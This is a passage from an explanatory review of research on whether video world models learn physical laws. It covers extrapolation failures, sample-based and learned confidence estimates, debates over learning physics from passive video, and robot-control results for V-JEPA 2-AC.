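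More recent models also still have difficulty combining physical laws. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning by video, found lower scores on scenes that involve several laws than on those that involve only gravity, momentum or inertia. When one law applies after another, each stage starts from the position and speed at the end of the previous one, so an early mistake affects every later stage.

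### Do the results apply to models trained on web video?

The main objections to Kang and colleagues' conclusions concern how simple the experiments were. The models were small, had not been pretrained on video, and were trained on clips of flat shapes whose motion depended on only two to four quantities. When so few quantities vary over so narrow a range, a model can reach almost zero training error by interpolating between examples, so training does little to favor a general rule. Web video contains much more varied motion, which may teach a model more general rules or may cover so many cases that the model seldom has to extrapolate.

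But constant-speed motion is also the easiest law to extend, because a program that continued the motion in the opening frames would be right at any speed. RIFT, which works from object positions, has this rule built into its equation, so it should handle a speed of 6 as easily as a speed of 2, provided the learned corrections stay close to zero. This expectation comes from the equation, not from a measurement.

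Kang and colleagues tested the objection about training by fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, a generator trained on web video, on their constant-speed clips for 300,000 steps.

| Model | Error within the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| True video, for comparison | 0.0099 | 0.0104 |
| 90-million-parameter model trained from scratch | 0.0138 | 0.3583 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.0505 | 0.9081 |

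Web training did not help the model extrapolate. Its errors were larger both within and outside the training range, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the difference between web footage and plain animations. However, the long fine-tuning on speeds of 1 to 4 may have taught the model to expect only those speeds. The result shows that web training does not prevent that, but it is weaker evidence of how the original model would handle an unusually fast ball in realistic footage.

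Later research has reproduced parts of the result. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* cites a 2026 study by Huberman and colleagues as further evidence that larger video diffusion models fail to extrapolate basic mechanics and instead imitate the nearest training example. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that generate still images. Accuracy was 96.8% when the requested size of an object fell between the trained sizes and 51.5% when it fell outside the trained range. For position, the figures were 97.4% and 29.7%. Position accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the trained area to 11% at 5.8 pixels. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. Since still images involve no motion, the difficulty is probably not specific to physics.

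*The Invisible Hand of Physics* probed video models and found some information about whether videos obey physical laws, even in models whose own videos broke those laws. The signal was weak, but it means a bad rollout does not prove that the network has learned nothing relevant.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) comes closest to a counterexample. It adapted six image-to-video models to clips of a hanging object during an earthquake, using ordinary training with no added penalty for breaking physical laws. The models learned what the paper calls a higher-order law of the object's response to shaking. But the object did not swing when a model started from only a single frame, so what a model appears to have learned also depends on its starting frames.

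*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted formulas to smaller models and used them to predict the validation loss of a model eight times larger, with 9 billion parameters, to within 3.6%. Validation loss is the error on clips held out of training, which here were also driving clips. The result is therefore consistent with Kang and colleagues, who saw improvement with scale within the trained range, and it leaves open whether scale helps with unfamiliar physics.

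### New appearance, unusual events and longer clips

The effect of appearance is difficult to isolate because realistic scenes differ from simple ones in many ways at once. IntPhys 2, for example, differs from IntPhys in how long objects stay hidden as well as in having more realistic scenes. *Apple-π* compares simulated and real scenes governed by the same laws, and models scored lower on the real ones. It attributes the gap to models' trouble identifying and tracking objects under realistic conditions. Real footage should be more familiar than simulation to a model trained mainly on web video, though, so clutter is a likelier cause than unfamiliarity.

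Accidents test whether a model will predict an unusual event when the evidence points to one. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 real clips of mishaps, including cooking mistakes and a child who stumbles while running. They marked the moment each accident became unavoidable and gave video generators only the footage before it. Without further guidance, the generators tended to continue the scene as a routine action with no accident.

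When a multimodal language model was given the same opening footage and described the likely accident in the prompt, the generated videos came closer to what really happened. This suggests that the generators can depict accidents but give them too little probability, although part of the prediction came from the language model. Peddi and colleagues use "out of distribution" for any departure from routine because they do not know what footage the generators were trained on. That footage may well have included accidents.

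The cooking clips also show how predictions get worse over time. Half of the clips are longer than 12.6 seconds, so the program has to generate the continuation in pieces, each starting from the end of the one before. Peddi and colleagues observed that motion became erratic, that people and backgrounds gradually changed, and that objects lost their places once the earliest frames were no longer part of the input. Zidan and colleagues list such compounding errors among the main unsolved problems of world models. If each piece wrongly sped up a ball by 5%, the ball would be 28% too fast after five pieces.

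Pulling later frames back towards the earlier ones is a simple remedy, but it can undo the event. A child who has begun to fall may go back to running. Peddi and colleagues therefore correct only the parts of the picture that are not moving, and make the correction harder to apply as the stored frames get older.

### Disagreement between samples

A video world model would be easier to trust if users could tell when a scene was unfamiliar to it. One possible sign is that several videos generated from the same start end differently.

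Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, developed a version of this called S-QUBED for generators that work from text. It separates two sources of disagreement:

*h(V | ℓ) = h(Z | ℓ) + h(V | Z)*

Here *h* is entropy, a measure of spread, *ℓ* is the user's prompt, *Z* is a more detailed version of it, and *V* is the video. The first term on the right measures how vague the prompt is. The second measures how much the videos vary when the prompt is detailed, which the researchers treat as the model's lack of knowledge. The program writes ten detailed versions of a prompt, generates ten videos from each, and measures how much the videos differ in a network's representation of them. The formula is exact only if each video could have come from just one detailed prompt. Otherwise the sum overstates the spread of the videos.

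Videos generated by Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2 tended to match the real clip less closely when the model's uncertainty was higher. The link was statistically clear on one set of captioned clips and weaker on another. The researchers measured the match with CLIP, which compares the general content of videos, so its scores would barely change if a ball fell at the wrong speed. They also did not test scenes chosen to be unfamiliar to the model.

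Disagreement between samples can be a misleading sign of failure. Samples should differ when an event is uncertain, as with a rolled die, even if the model understands the event well. They can also agree on a wrong answer, as when CogVideoX generated almost perfect bounces regardless of the seed.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's samples agree with each other more than they should. It used nine scenes with known odds, including a die, a roulette wheel, a ball rolling down a forked ramp, and a Galton board, in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of 11 bins. For each scene, six recent models each generated 32 videos from the same image and prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the outcomes. Its labels matched human labels in 93.8% of 162 sampled videos.

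The main measure is total variation distance, the share of probability that a model assigns to the wrong outcomes:

*TV = ½ Σ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|*

Here *p̂ᵢ* is the share of videos that end in outcome *i* and *pᵢ* is its true probability. Google's Veo 3.1 showed the same die face in all 32 videos, so that face has a share of 1 and the other five have 0, while the true probability of each is 1/6. The distance is ½ × (5/6 + 5 × 1/6), or 0.83. In another scene, a person reaches a junction and could turn left or right, and the person turned the same way in every Veo 3.1 video.

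Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 produced outcomes that differed significantly from the true odds. Most errors arose because too many videos showed the same few outcomes. With 32 videos, the test detects only large errors, so the other 16 combinations may also be inaccurate. Results varied more by scene than by model. HappyHorse-1.0, a generator from Alibaba, sent the ball down each branch of the fork equally often, but its die outcomes had a distance of 0.80 from the true odds.

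Many training sets probably include textbook events like these, so the results do not show how samples behave on unfamiliar scenes. They do show that even in ordinary scenes, agreement between samples is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. The samples agree partly because of the setting that strengthens the prompt's influence. Lowering it made the outcomes more varied but also made more of the videos unusable.

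### Confidence estimates learned in training

Another approach trains the model to estimate its own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method for video models that predict the results of a robot's actions. A small network uses the video model's internal features to estimate, for each tiny region of the compressed video, the probability that the prediction is within a chosen distance of the truth. C3 then turns these estimates into a coloured map of untrustworthy areas.

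One version trains the network with the Brier score, *(q − y)²*, where *q* is the predicted confidence and *y* is 1 if the region was right and 0 if not. The average penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the probability that the region is right. If regions of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a confidence of 1.0 gives 0.30.

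On test videos similar to the training data, confidence tended to be lower where errors were larger, but the correlation was modest (−0.37 for one version of the method and −0.17 for another). In one example, the video model added a nonexistent green object to the robot's gripper, and the uncertainty map marked the object as uncertain.

To test the method on unfamiliar scenes, the researchers made 50 real recordings with a robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: background, lighting, clutter, target object and the gripper's appearance. In the example maps, uncertainty rose as the arm approached an unfamiliar object, such as a skeleton, and grew over time under unfamiliar lighting. These examples are encouraging, but they do not show how often the method would miss an unfamiliar scene or raise a false alarm. The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar physics,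 because the changes were mostly to appearance and the researchers avoided noticeably altering how the robot moved.

The researchers acknowledge that the method's mathematical guarantee holds only for data like the training data. If predictions for a certain kind of region are right 70% of the time in the training videos, training with the Brier score teaches the network to report 70% confidence for such regions. In a new kitchen, predictions for regions the network can't distinguish from these might be right only 30% of the time, and nothing in the training would make the network lower its confidence.

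## Whether watching video is enough to learn physics

More varied video might repair many of these failures. Some researchers doubt that any amount of it would be enough, because a viewer never pushes, lifts or drops anything. The argument that watching is enough has four premises:

1. Video contains enough information to fix the physical facts, such as how heavy things are and how they respond to forces.
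2. A model has to represent those facts to predict video well.
3. Current training methods produce models that represent them.
4. Those representations support correct answers about interventions, such as what would happen if someone pushed a particular object.

The conclusion needs all four, so an opponent has to defeat only one.

### Two worlds that look the same

Two worlds could differ only in what is inside the sealed crates in a warehouse. In one world the crates are empty and weigh 10 kg each, and in the other they hold sand and weigh 200 kg each. If nobody ever touches a crate on camera, the two worlds' videos are identical, and the same training program would produce the same model from either set.

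Someone now pushes the crate with a force of 100 newtons, roughly the effort of holding a 10 kg bag. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the crate starts to slide when the push exceeds 0.3 × mass × 9.8, which is 29 newtons if it is empty and 588 if it is full, so only the empty crate slides. A model that gives a single answer is wrong in one of the two cases, so the best it can do is give each outcome a probability.

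Motion on camera does not always settle the matter either. A cart on a spring follows the equation:

*m ẍ + c ẋ + k x = 0*

Here *x* is the cart's position, *m* its mass, *c* the drag and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Dividing by *m* shows that the motion depends only on *c/m* and *k/m*. If drag is negligible, a 1 kg cart on a spring of stiffness 4 newtons per metre and a 2 kg cart on a spring of stiffness 8 newtons per metre both take 3.1 seconds to go back and forth once. But a steady push of 1 newton shifts the first cart's resting point by 25 cm and the second's by 12.5 cm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that real footage also usually omits the forces applied and the state of contact between objects. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), concludes that scaling up world models will require interventions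 as well as more clips.

Defenders of learning from video can reply that real footage differs from the warehouse. People often push crates and kick balls on camera, so a model can learn from their interventions. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) applies this reply to mass. Its model learned from video recorded by cameras worn by infants and young children, and it picked up regularities such as support and the transfer of force. On this view, mass is another regularity in what happens when objects touch. The paper's test of mass is preliminary. The researchers moved a light object, such as a foam cube, into a heavy one, such as a brick, then swapped the roles.

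The reply works for bricks and foam cubes, whose appearance suggests their weight. A sealed crate gives no such clue, so even a human viewer couldn't tell what it weighs. The thought experiment shows a limit on what anyone can learn about a particular object by looking. It leaves open whether video can teach the general rules of physics or a sensible range of weights for crates.

### Predicting well without the right law

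Even if the footage contains the physical facts, a network might predict well without representing them. Kang and colleagues' models, for example, were almost perfect at familiar speeds and failed at new ones. *Physics from Video* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such cases. A flexible enough decoder can correct for wrong physical values inside the model. Suppose the model's internal value for a falling ball's acceleration is 5 m/s² instead of 9.8. If the decoder stretches every distance by 1.96, the video still comes out right.

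The earthquake experiment in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, which used 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, offers evidence on both sides. The researchers checked whether wider swings took longer in the six adapted models' videos, as they do for a real pendulum:

*T(θ₀) = Tₙ (1 + θ₀²/16 + …)*

*θ₀* is the largest angle of the swing in radians, and *Tₙ* is the time a very small swing takes. The swing time grows by 7.1% as *θ₀* increases from 10° to 60°. In the training clips, the departure from a simple pendulum made up 0.74% of the squared movement, so a model could have left it out with almost no increase in error. Five of the six models reproduced the departure after seeing two seconds of swinging.

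But low error on test clips similar to the training clips was a poor sign of general knowledge. On those test clips, two networks trained from scratch on the same training data made only about half the error of the best adapted model, which started from Wan2.2. Yet neither network kept a lamp's shape when it had to start from a single picture of the lamp held at 45° or 60°. Both also merged three hanging objects into one, because every training clip showed one object in the middle. All six models pretrained on web video kept the three objects separate.

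A network may also hold the right information in a form that is hard to use. In the video encoders that Joseph and colleagues probed, motion is spread over many dimensions. They contrast these encoders with a network trained on simulations of physical equations. Other researchers could steer that network's physics by changing a few internal directions. Training on video does not guarantee that a network will represent physical variables this compactly.

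### Innate knowledge and built-in objects

The dispute over whether current training methods learn physics from video is partly about how much knowledge a learner must start with. Infants two and a half months old look longer when an object seems to jump from behind one screen to behind another than when it moves continuously between them. Some psychologists explain such findings with the core knowledge hypothesis, that people have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, space and number. If infants need such systems to learn physics, machines might need something similar.

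Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's IntPhys scores that knowledge of intuitive physics does not have to be built into a model. Their evidence is weaker for solidity and collisions, and they suggest that a model may have to interact with objects to learn how objects interact with each other.

DeepMind researchers had earlier built objects in. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, describe a model called PLATO, which works as follows:

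1. The program supplies a mask for each object in a frame, showing exactly which pixels belong to it, and keeps track of which object is which from frame to frame.
2. One network compresses each object's pixels into 16 numbers.
3. A second network uses the objects' histories and their effects on each other to predict each object's numbers in the next frame.

PLATO trained on 300,000 short simulated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding. The test videos showed different events, in sets of two possible and two impossible clips. PLATO got a set right if the impossible pair produced more total surprise than the possible pair, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison network compressed the whole scene into a single list of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object slots.

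| Concept | PLATO | Network without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Objects keep their direction unless something hits them | 73% | 69% |
| Permanence | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their properties | 66% | 49% |

The scores of the network without objects varied widely between training runs, and only its result on continuity was reliably above chance. PLATO showed clear effects after just 28 hours of training video. It also did well on another team's videos with unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. Without training, it showed no effect, so its physical knowledge did not come from the masks alone.

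PLATO is therefore a compromise between the two camps, with objects built in and their behaviour learned. Piloto and colleagues suspect that dividing a scene into objects keeps a network from memorizing whole scenes. In informal early experiments, the advantage of dividing scenes this way shrank when the training events resembled the test events. Their result shows that built-in objects help when training is limited to tens of hours or days of simple video, but a much larger network might still learn to separate objects by itself.

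### Training on what children see

Web video might also be the wrong footage for learning physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Ellen Su and colleagues at New York University trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then used IntPhys 2 to compare it with models trained on other footage or by another method.

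| Model | Training footage | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam, 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Tutorial videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed web video, 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that models may need data about a child's own movements and actions. But the test could hardly have shown an advantage for any footage, since even the model trained on about 3,700 times as much video scored near 50%.

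The SAYCam model also had very little training. According to the saved training record that Xu and Cai examined, it processed about 260 hours' worth of clips. Garrido and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on 128 hours of tutorials, repeated for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, about a thousand times as much. Xu and Cai trained their own head-camera model for longer than the SAYCam model, on clips from the 868-hour BabyView collection. By the end, it still scored near 50% on PLATO's test videos and had reached the mid-50s in percent on the first IntPhys. Even that model processed only about a hundredth as many clips as the original V-JEPA.

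*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* also describes a model trained on BabyView, and that model did learn about support and the transfer of force. It was tested differently, on the frames it predicted, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the training method, rather than the footage, may be at fault in the V-JEPA experiments.

### A million hours of watching and 62 hours of robot data

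V-JEPA 2 can fill in missing video, but it has no input for an action. To make it useful for controlling a robot, Assran and colleagues added a second stage of training. They froze the encoder, which had learned from more than a million hours of video, and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on top of it. The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

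Each recording gives the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand in every frame as seven numbers. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor receives the frames and actions so far and learns to predict the representation of the next frame. The recordings include failed attempts and are not labeled with what the operator was trying to do.

To carry out a task, the robot needs a picture of the desired result. The program looks for the actions *a* that minimize:

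*E(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_g ‖₁*

*P* is the predictor, *s* is the state of the hand, *z* is the representation of the current camera image, and *z_g* is the representation of the goal picture. The program tries 800 random actions, picks the next batch close to the best ones, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes one move and the program plans again, which takes about 16 seconds per move.

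Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a robot controller pretrained on over a million robot episodes and fine-tuned on the same collection of recordings. Each result is based on 20 attempts.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
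| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, so its success probably depended on the starting positions or goal pictures as well as the skill. For picking and placing, it also received pictures of the intermediate steps. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

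Training on more video did not guarantee better robot control. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, which was trained on 20 million hours of video, on the same kind of robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos was so slow that it could evaluate only a tenth as many actions, which may explain part of the gap.

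V-JEPA 2-AC supports a weaker claim than the argument's last premise. Watching video did not teach the model to predict the effects of its own actions, but it may have reduced the robot data needed to 62 hours. The model can predict what the camera will see after the hand moves 5 cm, but its action inputs specify only movement, not how hard the hand has to push.

### Explicit physical models chosen for each question

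Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues argue in *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) that AI systems that act in the physical world should not rely on general video predictors. Physical systems that look the same can respond differently to a push, so the researchers want a program to choose the simplest explicit physical model that can answer the question at hand. The model might be a single equation, a simulator or a learned component, as long as it includes the quantities that determine the answer.

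They illustrate this with three questions:

- Where on a ramp should someone release a ball so that it knocks over a cup of liquid? The answer depends on what the ball is made of and how full the cup is, and balls of steel and aluminium can look nearly the same.
- How should a robot pour half a glass of an unknown liquid? A honey-like liquid needs a longer tilt than a watery one. The robot first makes a test pour, the program finds the viscosity whose simulation best matches the result, and the robot then plans the real pour.
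- Can a truck cross a flooded road? The program builds a 3D map from aerial pictures, adds simulated water, and finds the crossing unsafe under the assumed conditions.

The tests of existing systems use ramp scenes like the first example and a separate wall-pushing task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received a picture of a ball above a water-filled cup and had to predict what would happen. With little description, it sometimes predicted that the ball would miss the cup. When the description was full, it named the right effects, such as sloshing, but often said only that the cup might tip, whereas in the simulation the cup tipped and spilled.

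That hedge is partly correct. The description did not give the cup's weight or its grip on the platform, and Thorpe and colleagues want a model to report uncertainty when the evidence leaves the outcome open. The failures of LTX-2, an open video generator, are clearer. Its prompt stated that the ball would knock over the cup, but in the video the ball and cup moved wrongly after contact and the water behaved erratically. The paper shows only two such scenes.

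V-JEPA 2-AC had to push over or slide a freestanding wall. A wall of thickness *w* pushed at height *h* tips before it slides if its friction coefficient with the floor is larger than *w*/(2*h*). A push 20 cm up a wall 10 cm thick tips it if the coefficient is 0.5 and slides it if the coefficient is 0.2, although both floors may look the same. V-JEPA 2-AC chose plausible-looking movements that roughly matched the intended push, but it did not reliably adapt them when the researchers changed the wall's material to concrete. The researchers give no success rates, and the model had trained on real footage of an arm at a table, so the simulated wall was unfamiliar in other ways too.

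The proposed alternative is also unfinished. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledge that no program can yet choose the right model for an arbitrary question, which they call the central open problem.

### The best reply for learning from video

An explicit model does not solve the problem of the sealed crates, because its equation needs the crate's mass, which a passive observer cannot supply. Thorpe and colleagues accept this limit, so their robot makes a test pour. A learned model can also use a test. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, giving a learned model a clip of an agent interacting with a scene more than doubled its success at sliding a puck of unknown mass and friction.

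The earthquake experiment strengthens the reply because shaking the ceiling is an intervention. The researchers changed or stopped the shaking halfway through a clip, in ways that no training clip contained. The model built on Wan2.2 followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately. It was trained on about 17 hours of simulated swinging, a small amount compared with its earlier training on general video.

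Given the lamp's true length, the exact equation of motion had an error of 11.5 mm. Given a wrong length, its error rose to between 175 and 214 mm, while the learned model's stayed at 38 to 39 mm, because the learned model estimated the length from the picture and relied little on the number it was given. A learned model can therefore be safer when the supplied values are doubtful but can be estimated from the picture, although an explicit model is more accurate when the values are right.

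A hanging lamp is a favourable case, however, because its mass cancels out of the equation and its visible shape largely determines how it swings. A crate's visible shape does not reveal its weight. The method also did badly on contact. A block rocking on a floor should lose some of its spin at each impact, but the generated loss was at most 31% of the true one.

More interaction data does not fully solve the problem either. *WoW* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter video model trained on 2 million robot recordings, on the theory that physical intuition must come from large-scale interaction. The model still produced unstable and physically impossible results, and the researchers used language models to judge its videos and revise its instructions.

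The two sides therefore dispute different premises:

| Position | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|
| Thorpe and colleagues | That video fixes the physical facts, and so that a video predictor can be trusted about interventions |
| Su and colleagues | That current training finds the physics, even in the footage a child sees |
| Piloto and colleagues | That a network finds it as readily without built-in objects |
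| Garrido and colleagues | None for permanence, but they allow that learning about collisions may require acting |
| Assran and colleagues | That watching alone supports answers about interventions, which is why they add robot data |

Defenders and critics both accept that a robot has to act, or at least see the results of its actions, but they disagree about how to turn those results into a prediction. Thorpe and colleagues would use them to set the values in an explicit model, while Assran and colleagues would use them to train a predictor on top of what the network learned by watching. A direct comparison would give both systems the same test push on the same sealed crates, then have each compute how hard to push next.
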